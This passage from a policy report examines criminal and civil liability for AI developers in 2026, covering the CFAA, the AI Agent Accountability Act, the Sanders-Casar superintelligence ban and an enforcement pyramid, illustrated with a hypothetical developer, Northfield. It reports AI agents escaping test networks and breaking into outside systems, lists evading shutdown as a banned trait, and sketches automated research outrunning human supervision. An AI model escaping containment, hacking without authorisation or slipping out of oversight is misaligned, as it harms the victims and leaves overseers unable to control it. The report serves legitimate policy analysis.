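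The doctrine wouldn't apply to Northfield's chief executive under the CFAA. The cases above rest on a food and drug law that includes a minor offence with no mental element, and the CFAA has no such offence. Congress could create one for AI, such as running dangerous agents without proper containment. An executive who had the power to require containment but failed to use it could then be guilty without having heard of Calder.

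Failure-to-prevent offences punish the company instead. Under Britain's Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win business for it, unless it can show it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Since September 2025 a similar offence has covered large organisations that fail to prevent fraud. Both offences carry an unlimited fine for the organisation but no prison sentence for individuals.

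These offences don't cover AI agents now, because a person must first commit the bribery or fraud. But a legislature could adapt them by making a company guilty if its AI agent did something that would be a crime if a person did it, unless the company had reasonable safeguards. Northfield would then have to prove that its safeguards were reasonable.

### Investigations into the 2026 incidents

*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reported on 13 October that nobody had filed criminal charges over the Hugging Face and Australian break-ins. An investigation could still be under way, because US grand juries work in secret. Techdirt reports a suggestion that the Justice Department might be more eager to prosecute if the agents had attacked critical infrastructure or belonged to a Chinese company.

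The known cases against OpenAI are civil, so they cannot send anyone to prison. Besides California's lawsuit, Dickinson Wright describes one from Florida's attorney general, who is also suing chief executive Sam Altman personally. The Florida suit asks a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued under California's computer crime statute, which allows civil claims as well as prosecutions. The Federal Trade Commission's probe of AI companies is civil too.

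### What the AI Agent Accountability Act would change

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to close the gap over intent. Murphy said it would force the heads of big AI companies to develop AI responsibly or "face prison time".

According to MeriTalk, the bill would apply parts of the CFAA to operators, meaning anyone who knowingly runs an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. The prosecutor would have to show that the wholesaler knew it was running the agent, but not that it intended the break-in. Software can't be reckless in the legal sense, so a court would presumably ask whether the wholesaler was. A developer that runs its own agents in a test could also count as an operator.

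The test for developers' criminal liability would be the same as for civil liability. A developer would be liable if it left out safeguards even though it knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack. The table applies the operator and developer tests to variations on the Calder case.

| Situation | Under the CFAA now | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| The wholesaler had no warning that the agent might break in | Not guilty | Probably not guilty |
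| The wholesaler kept using the agent after an earlier break-in | Probably not guilty | Could be guilty as an operator |
| Northfield knew the agent could hack and added reasonable safeguards | Not guilty | Not guilty as a developer |
| Northfield knew the agent could hack and skipped an obvious safeguard | Probably not guilty | Could be guilty as a developer |
| A small company adapted a model and never checked whether it could hack | Not guilty | Could be guilty if it had reason to know and lacked reasonable safeguards |

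The bill would also let federal and state attorneys general ask courts to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences. This might allow them to act on an attempt, before an agent had done much damage, whereas a prosecutor has to wait for an offence.

### Is "reason to know" enough for prison?

The main objection to the developer offence is that it could punish people for a danger they never noticed. Mondaq's *Artificial Guilt* explains that society typically reserves criminal punishment for deliberate conduct because the punishment has such severe consequences. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that speakers at a congressional panel in October warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law.

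Hawley had earlier described a narrower offence. In September he wrote that prosecutors should be able to charge companies that know their agents can commit crimes and fail to create reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. The GUARD Act, which he leads and Murphy co-sponsors, also sets a higher bar. Its sexual content offence applies to companies that "knowingly" make such AI companions available to minors (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal and Murphy Cosponsor Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*).

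For frontier developers, though, "reason to know" may matter less than it seems. They test their models for hacking ability and publish the results, so they can hardly deny that they knew. A trial would depend mostly on whether their safeguards were reasonable, and there is no settled standard for that. Suppose Northfield decided against a $10 million filter because its engineers honestly expected it to prevent one $5 million break-in a year, when a careful estimate would have been five a year. That mistake would make Northfield negligent in a civil case, and under the bill it might also make the company criminally liable.

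Hawley replies that people are responsible for the damage they cause, and that developers would train their agents more carefully if they were liable. He also says companies can't call their products out of control while avoiding responsibility for them. These are good arguments for making developers pay but weaker arguments for prison, because the principle he invokes, "if you break it, you pay for it", describes compensation. Ohm accepted a role for criminal law but urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

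A better defence of "reason to know" is that if the law required actual knowledge, a company that tested its agent and found that it could hack would be easier to convict than one that never tested. Courts already treat people as knowing something if they strongly suspect it and deliberately avoid finding out, but that rule doesn't cover a company that simply never bothered to test.

American courts also imprison some people for negligence. In *United States v. Hanousek* (1999), an appeals court upheld a six-month prison sentence for a railway supervisor in Alaska after a contractor's digger hit an oil pipeline and polluted a river. The supervisor was off duty at the time, but he had failed to make sure the pipe was protected. The court held that ordinary negligence was enough for a conviction under the Clean Water Act, which sets a maximum of one year in prison for a first negligent offence.

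Hanousek's duty was much clearer than an AI developer's, because covering a pipe near heavy machinery is an obvious precaution. Congress could reduce the unfairness by defining minimum safeguards in advance. It could also reserve prison for people who knew of a serious risk and ignored it, and impose only fines on companies that had reason to know of the risk but didn't. Under that rule, a manager who read about earlier break-ins and removed the filter anyway could still go to prison.

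## Should building dangerous AI be a crime?

The AI Agent Accountability Act would punish people for damage their AI agents had already done. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would make it a crime to build or possess certain AI systems, even if those systems never harmed anyone.

### What the bill would forbid

Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Both went to committee and will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first.

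The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, but its sponsors changed the definition of superintelligence before introducing the bill. The 3 September summary from Sanders and Casar covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The introduced version covers AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", according to the sponsors' announcement in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. It also covers AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. A model that only equalled people in many fields would have been illegal under the first wording but not under the second. Some press accounts, such as MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, give the older wording.

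A second ban covers much less powerful systems. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the introduced text, which bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The first is an ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others include evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and improving the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a Hong Kong news report. A system with any one of these characteristics would be illegal even if it were only used internally, so the ban would reach models like the unreleased one that took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

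The bill would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold as the EU's and a tenth of California's. Until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one not already on the market. Read strictly, the pause would prevent a developer from fine-tuning a model to fix a safety flaw.

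Nobody can say how long the pause would last. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, but the Senate didn't confirm its first director until 2013. Opponents of AI could prolong the pause by refusing to fund or staff the new department.

### Who could go to prison

The penalties depend on a person's position as well as on what they did.

| Who breaks the law | Penalty |
|---|---|
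| Certain company decision-makers who act recklessly | A fine and up to 20 years in prison |
| Individuals outside any company who act recklessly | A fine and up to 20 years in prison |
| Company employees who do not make the decisions | A 10-year ban from the AI industry |
| Companies | Loss of authorisation, forfeiture of assets and forced dissolution |

The sponsors call forced dissolution the "corporate death penalty". As MeriTalk explains, a company would lose its charter and permanently stop doing business.

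If Northfield, the imaginary developer, trained a new model during the pause, the director who approved the work could go to prison, while the engineers who did it could lose their careers. This division is sensible because junior staff have little say over what a company builds. But it treats outsiders harshly. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* lists "unaffiliated individuals" among those who face prison, so a hobbyist working alone could receive a heavier punishment than an engineer who did the same thing at Northfield.

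Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, and executives' public statements provide plenty of evidence that they are aware of it. In November, for example, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and warned that people might lose control of it, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Executives might stop making such statements if prosecutors could use them to help secure convictions.

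### Would today's models be illegal?

Anthropic's Claude models are a useful test case for the bill because so much is known about them. Whether they count as superintelligent depends on which humans they are compared with. If examiners divided intellectual work into 20 fields, a model might exceed the performance of the average graduate in 14 of them (70 percent) but that of the leading specialist in only three (15 percent).

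A petition from the Future of Life Institute avoids this problem by defining superintelligence as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Nobody has built such a system, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. The bill's other test, whether a system could disempower humanity, is even harder to apply because no evaluator could safely carry it out.

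The precursor ban is more likely to cover Claude. In November the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, Reason reports. If AI caused more than half of a doubling, it raised the pace of progress by more than 50 percent. A jury might or might not think this "greatly" accelerates research. The word "automate" is no easier to apply, because Claude can do many research tasks by itself but does not run the whole process.

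The bill's supporters also disagree about what today's AI can do. The sponsors' announcement states that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Representative Ro Khanna, who backs the bill, said in September that nobody could yet build self-improving AI, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. Khanna was describing a system that trains itself without people, which is much harder to build than one that speeds up their work. The bill needs to specify which of the two it forbids.

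Existing AI more clearly has the hacking trait, since Claude models have already broken into real systems during tests. If the ability to carry out an unauthorised attack is enough, Reason is right that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. Anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model with the same ability would possess an illegal system. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so officials might order changes instead of prosecuting. Until they did, developers and users would depend on prosecutors choosing not to charge them.

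### Khanna's bill and proposals abroad

Khanna announced his own bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, on 28 September. It would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). It would also create a federal agency and put independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory.

Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* describes proposed criminal penalties for developers who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, or who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. These offences are much easier to understand than the precursor ban, because an engineer knows whether she has switched off a model's logs but may not know what the model "could lead to".

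Khanna did not appear to have introduced the bill by early December. At a hearing on 4 December he repeated his call for a US-China treaty to pause work on self-improving AI, but conceded that a comprehensive treaty would not happen soon under President Trump, according to EdexLive's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI*. Casar has also suggested a "skinny bill" for the new Congress that would cover only self-improvement, which he thinks some Republicans might support. Trump would be a serious obstacle to any of these bills. He told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

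In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted. The bill aims to prevent the development of superintelligence in the UK and beyond. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that private members' bills like this one very rarely become law, because Parliament has little time for them.

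Other campaigners want an international prohibition. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an essay in Persuasion, argues that no technical method for controlling AI vastly smarter than people is in sight. Each country would probably still need criminal law to enforce a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, requires its members to pass criminal laws against the activities it bans.

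### When may the state punish a risk?

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that the state may use force against someone only to prevent harm to others. A ban on superintelligence has that aim, but Mill also discussed things that people can use for both good and harm. If people bought poison only to commit murder, he wrote, the state could rightly ban its sale. Because poison also has legitimate uses, he preferred warning labels and a register of buyers.

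By Mill's reasoning, a system whose only notable ability was overthrowing governments would be a good candidate for a ban. A model that finds software flaws is more like ordinary poison, because defenders and attackers both want that ability. For example, both wanted to know about the PHP flaws that AI helped uncover in 2026.

Joel Feinberg developed Mill's principle in *Harm to Others* (1984). He held that the graver a possible harm is, the less likely it needs to be to justify a ban, but that useful conduct should be banned only if the harm is more likely. Drunk driving shows how small a risk the law may punish, since every trip is a crime. Americans report in surveys that they make well over 100 million drunk-driving trips a year, and the resulting crashes kill more than 10,000 people, or roughly one for every 10,000 trips.

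If a drunk-driving trip has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing one person, and a new AI model has the same chance of killing a million, the model would cause 100 deaths on average, a million times as many as the trip. This is a strong argument for treating the most dangerous projects as crimes. But any figure for AI is a judgement, while the figure for drunk driving comes from decades of records. AI research may also lead to new medicines, and drunk driving has almost no value to society.

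The legal philosopher Douglas Husak wanted stricter limits on what a state may make criminal. In *Overcriminalization* (2008), he set four conditions for an offence that punishes the creation of a risk:

1. The risk must be substantial.
2. The offence must actually make the harm less likely.
3. The state must be entitled to punish someone who caused the same harm directly and on purpose.
4. The offender must be blameworthy in relation to that harm.

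The third condition is easy to meet, because killing people is already a crime. The other conditions are harder for the Sanders-Casar bill to meet. Superforecasters and AI experts disagree about whether the risk is substantial, and the chance that any one model with a precursor trait will cause a catastrophe must be far lower than the overall chance. The bill's effect on that risk depends largely on what developers in other countries do.

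Blame depends on what the defendant was reckless about. A researcher might realise that her program could greatly accelerate AI development but have good reasons to think it can't escape her control. If recklessness about the program's ability to accelerate development were enough for a conviction, she could go to prison. Husak's fourth condition would protect her, because she has not knowingly risked a catastrophe.

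### Is prison the last resort?

Husak also argued that the state should not use criminal law if a milder measure would work as well. The Sanders-Casar bill already contains several milder measures. Developers would need authorisation for advanced models, and the department could inspect the models before release. According to Tom's Guide, it could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it.

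Prison would add little if companies obeyed those orders, and there is little evidence about how many would disobey. In the closest case so far, the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, and Anthropic disabled both in response, according to Persuasion. The drug laws described earlier combine approval with criminal penalties for sellers who evade it, so using both is not unusual. But Congress could start with prison for people who defy an official order and extend it later if that proved too weak.

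### Can people know what is forbidden?

People must be able to know in advance what a criminal law forbids. US courts can strike down a law that is too vague for ordinary people to understand or that gives police and prosecutors too much freedom to choose their targets.

In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had disagreed for years about which crimes qualified. They had to imagine a typical case of each crime and guess how dangerous it was. The Court added that laws are usually acceptable when they apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did.

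The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence has a similar weakness, because a court would have to predict the future of a technology. Almost any advance might qualify, including a faster chip. The problem is much smaller if only the six listed traits count. Even then, a developer may discover only after building a model that it has one of them. The recklessness requirement protects a developer who had no reason to expect the trait, but not one who knows what a model can do and is unsure whether the law forbids it.

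The pause gives developers much better warning, because they can estimate a model's training computation before they train it. Congress could make the precursor ban clearer by tying each trait to a published test, such as taking over a particular simulated network. Companies might then train models to fail the test, so officials would have to keep changing it, and each new version would need a start date that gave developers time to comply.

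### How far do the weapons laws support a ban?

Sanders and Casar compare the 20-year maximum sentence in their AI bill with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Federal law is harsher on people who take part in developing an atomic weapon, with a minimum sentence of 25 years, but they must have done so knowingly, while the AI bill requires only recklessness.

| Law | Forbidden conduct | State of mind | Prison sentence |
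|---|---|---|---|
| US atomic weapons law | Helping to develop, make or acquire an atomic weapon | Knowledge | 25 years to life |
| US smallpox law | Making or possessing the virus without federal authority | Knowledge | 25 years to life |
| US law on biological agents | Possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies | Knowledge | Up to 10 years |
| Chinese law on edited embryos, from 2021 | Implanting a gene-edited human embryo | Intent | Up to 3 years, or 7 in especially serious cases |
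| Sanders-Casar bill | Building or possessing superintelligence or a system with a precursor trait | Recklessness | Up to 20 years |

The comparison with nuclear weapons holds for the scale of the possible harm and for the idea of acting before anyone uses the weapon. Both technologies also need large, expensive facilities that a government can find. But an atomic bomb is useful only as a weapon or a threat, while a frontier model can write software and answer medical questions. Inspectors can also measure how far someone has enriched uranium, but no instrument measures how close a model is to superintelligence.

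The smallpox law is a better model for a precise ban. It covers the virus and any derivative that shares more than 85 percent of its genetic sequence. A laboratory can check whether a virus meets that threshold, although 85 percent is a somewhat arbitrary cutoff.

The law on other biological agents shows how to deal with dual use. The same bacterium may be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in someone's garage, because the offence depends on whether the person has a peaceful reason to hold it. An AI law could similarly allow a security company to keep a model that can hack. But an AI model is easier to copy than a bacterium, and a legitimate owner can accidentally let it loose, as OpenAI did during a test in July.

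The case of He Jiankui is the closest example of imprisoning a scientist who used a new technology recklessly. In November 2018 he announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. It also convicted two colleagues and found that the group had forged ethics documents.

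China had no specific offence against implanting edited embryos when He Jiankui did it, so the court convicted him of practising medicine illegally. The legislature later added one. It covers a single act that scientists in the field would recognise, and it does not cover laboratory research on embryos. An AI law could likewise forbid a particular step, such as giving an untested model control of its own training.

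He Jiankui's case was much simpler in other ways. He ran a small project that most of his profession condemned, and the children he put at risk already existed. Frontier AI involves thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars, and many experts consider the work valuable. Jailing one scientist could stop He's project, but not an industry whose other members were determined to continue.

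### Would the threat of prison work?

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard model of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In its simplest form, a person breaks the law if

gain from the crime > *p* × *S*,

where *p* is the probability of punishment and *S* is the cost of the sentence to that person. A 2 percent chance of 20 years in prison comes to 0.4 expected years. A 50 percent chance of two years comes to one expected year, so it should deter people more even though the sentence is a tenth as long.

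Suppose a manager would pay $5 million to avoid each year in prison, and a forbidden training run would earn her a $3 million bonus. If she faces a 2 percent chance of a 20-year sentence, the expected cost to her is $2 million, so she goes ahead. If she faces a 50 percent chance of a two-year sentence, the expected cost is $5 million, so she doesn't. With only a 2 percent chance of punishment, it would take a 50-year sentence to deter her as much.

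Becker's model treats a higher probability of punishment and a longer sentence as interchangeable, but the criminologist Daniel Nagin found that the certainty of getting caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. His review of decades of research, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), also found that lengthening an already long sentence has little effect. One reason is that people give less weight to years in the distant future.

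Most of that research concerns ordinary crimes such as burglary. Executives may calculate more carefully than burglars, and they have more to lose from even a short sentence. But a 2016 review of corporate crime research by Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues also gives little support for relying on punishment alone. It found the clearest benefits when governments combined several measures, such as inspections and penalties.

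The Sanders-Casar bill would deter large training runs far better than it would deter people from modifying downloaded models. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would keep 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips busy for about a month at 40 percent of their top speed. Chip sales, electricity use and cloud records would all leave traces, so a developer would have good reason to expect officials to notice. A person who gives a downloaded model a forbidden ability needs far less equipment and might do it at home. Even the threat of 20 years in prison would do little to deter that person, because officials would seldom find out.

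This also suggests that a government should spend money on catching illegal projects. Suppose the new department had a 10 percent chance of catching one, and the sentence was ten years. In Becker's model, hiring enough inspectors to raise that chance to 40 percent would deter as much as raising the sentence to 40 years. By Nagin's evidence it would deter considerably more, and it might also let officials stop the project before it caused harm.

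### What prison adds to a fine

Punishment after a catastrophe can't compensate the dead, and if people have lost control of AI, there may be no court left to impose it. To be useful, the law has to act on earlier steps. This is the best reason to punish dangerous development itself, as criminal law already punishes drunk driving and the possession of smallpox.

Prison also affects people whom fines do not. California's maximum penalty is trivial for a company of Northfield's size, and shareholders would pay it. A much larger fine could bankrupt the company, but raising it beyond that point would not deter executives any further. Steven Shavell argued in a 1985 article on prison and other non-monetary penalties that the state should prefer fines because they cost society less, but that prison may be necessary if offenders can't pay for the harm, expect to escape detection or stand to gain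 a great deal. All three conditions could apply to an executive racing to build superintelligence.

A criminal ban could also help employees who refuse to build dangerous AI. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), the California Supreme Court let a man sue his employer for allegedly firing him because he refused to take part in illegal price-fixing. An engineer could make a similar claim if a Californian AI company fired her for refusing to work on an illegal model. Employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, have signed a statement supporting such a law, the Sanders-Casar bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

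The sponsors also argue that companies have not kept their word. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if they could not make it safe. A criminal law would bind all American developers, so a company could stop without losing ground to domestic rivals. A civil rule could do the same if the penalty were large enough to make every company obey.

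### What a ban could cost

An unclear ban would discourage more work than it forbids. If the penalty were 20 years in prison, a careful lawyer would tell Northfield to avoid any project that might count as automating research. That could include safety work, such as using AI to search other models for hidden faults. The public would lose the benefits of that work, and nobody would be able to identify the people harmed by the loss, as they could after an accident.

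A law that most of the industry was already breaking would also give presidents too much power. The Justice Department could not prosecute everyone, so it would have to choose. A president could spare companies that supported him and threaten the rest, and even a company that expected to win in court might give in.

A conviction can destroy a company even if it is later overturned. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in the Enron scandal, and the firm, which employed about 28,000 people in the United States, collapsed. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm could not be revived. Forced dissolution would carry the same danger, so a court should at least wait until all appeals are over before dissolving a company.

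The most serious objection is that dangerous work might move abroad. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned in September that the United States would "lose the race to China" if it smothered innovation, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). Suppose American developers create 70 percent of the world's risk from AI, and a ban stops all their work at home. If a third of that work moved to countries where it was twice as dangerous, the world's risk would fall by only about 23 percent, and if half of it moved, the risk would not fall at all.

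Those figures are invented, and such a large move would be difficult because developers need advanced chips, and the United States can restrict chip exports. The bill would direct the government to use export controls and to seek international agreements. China may want limits too, since its government does not want to lose control of AI either. But a permanent American ban is much easier to justify once other leading countries have agreed to one, because its effect on the risk no longer depends on those countries choosing to hold back.

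### A narrower offence

Congress could avoid much of the vagueness by punishing people who knowingly defy a clear order. If a regulator told Northfield in writing to stop training a model and the director carried on, the court would not have to decide what superintelligence means. The same would be true if an engineer secretly disabled a shutdown mechanism that the law required. Lying to officials about a matter within their authority is already a federal crime, usually with a maximum sentence of five years, so a director who falsely told the regulator that training had stopped could be prosecuted for that too.

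Making it a crime to defy a regulator's order to stop would probably not have prevented the break-ins of 2026, because no official is known to have told OpenAI or Anthropic to stop the tests that led to them. The law would work only if the regulator noticed a danger early enough to issue the order, so it would not cover a developer that built something catastrophic before the regulator knew about it. Congress could partly fill that gap by making it a crime to start a training run above a compute threshold without notifying the regulator.

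## How do the responses compare on the same risk?

Disclosure law, a power to block models, public investment, civil liability and criminal law help in different situations. For example, a check before release would not stop an agent that escapes during a test, and a lawsuit cannot stop a developer that has not yet harmed anyone. Three cases involving Northfield, the imaginary developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, show where each response would help.

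### An agent under test damages another company

Northfield tests an unreleased agent's hacking ability. The agent escapes from the test network, breaks into the computers of Calder, a hospital supplier, and corrupts its records. Repairs cost $2 million.

Before the break-in, disclosure law would have required Northfield to publish and follow a safety framework, which helps only if the framework promises strong containment. After the break-in, perhaps no US state would receive a report. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found that no escape so far had clearly met the states' definition of a reportable incident. When an incident isn't reportable, companies decide for themselves when to disclose it. OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in, and then wrote to a general public inbox.

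If officials checked models only before release, any decision to block one would come too late. If their power to block models also covered internal use, they could demand a safer test network beforehand or halt the tests afterwards.

Public money could pay for better containment methods and help Calder fix its weaknesses. In October, three US agencies published practices for handling incidents during AI training, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The practices are voluntary, so Northfield could ignore them.

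Civil liability suits this case best because the victim's loss is modest and the company can pay for it. But it fails if Calder never learns whose agent broke in. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends requiring more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator.

Criminal law would do little, since nobody intended the break-in. It could apply if an employee saw the agent inside Calder's computers and let it continue.

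### A model helps a novice towards a biological weapon

Northfield releases a model with faulty safeguards, and a man with no laboratory training uses it to produce a dangerous virus. Police might catch him in time, or he might start an epidemic.

Disclosure law would require Northfield to summarise its tests for biological risk, but the company could publish worrying results and release the model anyway. A report after an incident might help investigators, but only if Northfield knew that its model was involved.

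A power to block models could help most with this risk, because a regulator could hold a model back until its safeguards worked. But the regulator would need a test that detected the danger, and laboratory trials with novices take months.

Public investment in vaccines and early detection would help whichever model the man used, and even if he used none, but it would probably not save the first people infected.

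Civil liability would be weak because damages for 100,000 deaths, at $9 million each, would equal 45 years of Northfield's revenue. The company would also argue that the man's crime, not its model, caused the deaths.

Criminal law could stop the man before he hurt anyone, because possessing such a virus without a peaceful purpose is already a crime. But the threat of prison might not deter someone prepared to die. Northfield's staff would usually be guilty only if they had meant to help him or had lied to officials about the model.

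### A developer automates its research until nobody can supervise it

In January, Northfield's AI systems propose 1,000 changes a week to its next model, and 200 researchers check all of them, five each. The number of changes doubles every two months, reaching 16,000 a week by September. The researchers can then check only about 6 percent, although nobody chose to give up supervision and nothing has visibly gone wrong.

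There is therefore no incident to report. California's requirement for regular summaries of risks from internal use would be more useful, although Northfield writes the summaries itself. Governor Newsom's proposal to make companies disclose how much computing power they use to automate research would give officials an earlier warning.

A check before release would never happen, because Northfield hasn't released anything. A regulator with power over internal use could require people to review at least half of all changes. That rule would take effect in March, when the number of changes reached 2,000 a week, and Northfield would have to hire more reviewers or slow down. It could also tell its reviewers to approve changes without reading them properly, so inspectors would have to check the quality of the reviews.

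Publicly funded researchers could develop tools that let each person check more work. Northfield might use the same tools to automate even faster.

Civil liability offers nothing before a loss of control, since there is no victim, and after a severe one there might be no court to sue in. Criminal law could work only beforehand, and only if it prohibited a clearly defined act, such as defying an order to restore supervision. It would not deter executives who believed they were still in control.

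### The responses side by side

The table rates the responses on the six criteria for proportionality. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence up to December 2026. The criminal law ratings cover developers and their staff, not people who misuse a model.

| Criterion | Disclosure law | Power to block models | Public investment | Civil liability | Criminal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the severity and likelihood of harm justify it? | **Good**: recorded break-ins are enough to justify a light duty | **Fair**: the possible harm is grave, but tests measure the danger only roughly | **Good**: cyberattacks and epidemics also happen without AI | **Good**: developers pay more only if they cause more harm | **Fair**: good grounds for punishing people who knowingly risk many lives, but weak grounds for punishing capable research |
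| Effectiveness | **Fair** in all three cases: officials learn more, but Northfield can carry on | **Good** for the biological case if the tests work; **poor** for the other two unless it covers internal use | **Good** for the biological case, because defences work against any model; **fair** for the others, because Northfield can ignore the findings | **Good** for the break-in, because Northfield can pay; **poor** for the others, because it can't pay or has no victim yet | **Poor** for the break-in, which nobody intended; **fair** for the others if the law punishes defying an order |
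| Would nothing milder do as well? | **Good**: companies that report voluntarily have often reported late | **Fair**: nothing milder can recall open weights, but an emergency order may be enough for other models | **Good**: it restricts nobody | **Good**: developers choose their own precautions | **Poor**: governments have hardly tried orders and large fines on frontier developers |
| Cost, including lost benefits | **Good**: large developers already produce most of the documents | **Fair**: a short review is affordable, but a long one delays useful products | **Good**: budgets are tiny beside developers' spending | **Fair**: legal fees and excessive caution cost money even if nothing goes wrong | **Poor**: people lose their liberty, and a vague offence deters safe research |
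| Reversibility | **Good**: legislators can easily amend a reporting duty | **Fair**: officials can lift a block but can't restore the lost time | **Good**: a government can redirect next year's budget | **Fair**: legislators can change the rule, but abandoned products may not return | **Poor**: an appeal can't give back years in prison |
| What it teaches | **Fair**: reports are useful, but most near misses fall outside the laws | **Good** with a licence, because developers must supply evidence; **fair** with an emergency order | **Good**: it pays for measurement directly | **Fair**: courts can obtain records, but settlements often keep them secret | **Poor**: people who fear prosecution say less |

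Adding up the ratings would be misleading. Public investment scores well partly because it places no requirements on developers, but for the same reason it can't stop a dangerous release.

### How the responses depend on one another

A law that forbids releasing a model above some level of danger needs a test to measure that level. Public bodies such as AISI and CAISI do much of the work of developing such tests. Courts could use the same tests when deciding whether a developer took reasonable care.

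Public testers need access to models and internal records, and a law can guarantee that access. Voluntary access has limits even when a company cooperates. GovAI notes that voluntary investigations into some of the 2026 incidents produced specific lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was narrow.

The EU's AI Office has legal powers that Britain's AISI lacks. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. AISI could only have asked OpenAI for more information. The EU's position is not entirely secure, though, because the AI Act may not have required OpenAI to report an attack that killed nobody and did no serious damage to property.

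A government could therefore waste effort by introducing these responses in the wrong order. For example, officials couldn't apply a danger threshold until someone had a usable test for it, and prosecutors couldn't use a law against defying a regulator's orders until a regulator had the power to issue them.

### The enforcement pyramid

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a way to combine mild and severe measures in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They arranged a regulator's options in a pyramid, with the cheap, gentle ones that it uses most often at the bottom and the harshest at the top. If Northfield failed to send a required risk summary, the regulator might take these steps:

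1. explain the duty and ask for the summary
2. send a formal warning with a deadline
3. impose a fine
4. order Northfield to stop training the model
5. prosecute a director who knowingly defied the order.

Most companies should comply at one of the lower levels of enforcement, which saves money and keeps relations friendly. Braithwaite argues in *Responsive regulation* that they have more reason to cooperate at these levels if they know that the regulator can move up. They have less reason if the regulator can only prosecute, because they know it will hardly ever do so over a late document.

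Braithwaite also argues that money will corrupt regulation unless a third party takes part alongside the state and business. For frontier AI, the third party could be a campaign group or an independent evaluator.

The pyramid assumes that companies break rules repeatedly and that society survives each violation. Those assumptions are reasonable for missing documents and most break-ins, but one released virus could kill thousands of people before the regulator had sent a warning. Escalation can also be too slow for gradual violations. If Northfield's regulator spent two months on each of the first four steps, the share of changes that people checked could fall from 100 percent to 6 percent in those eight months.

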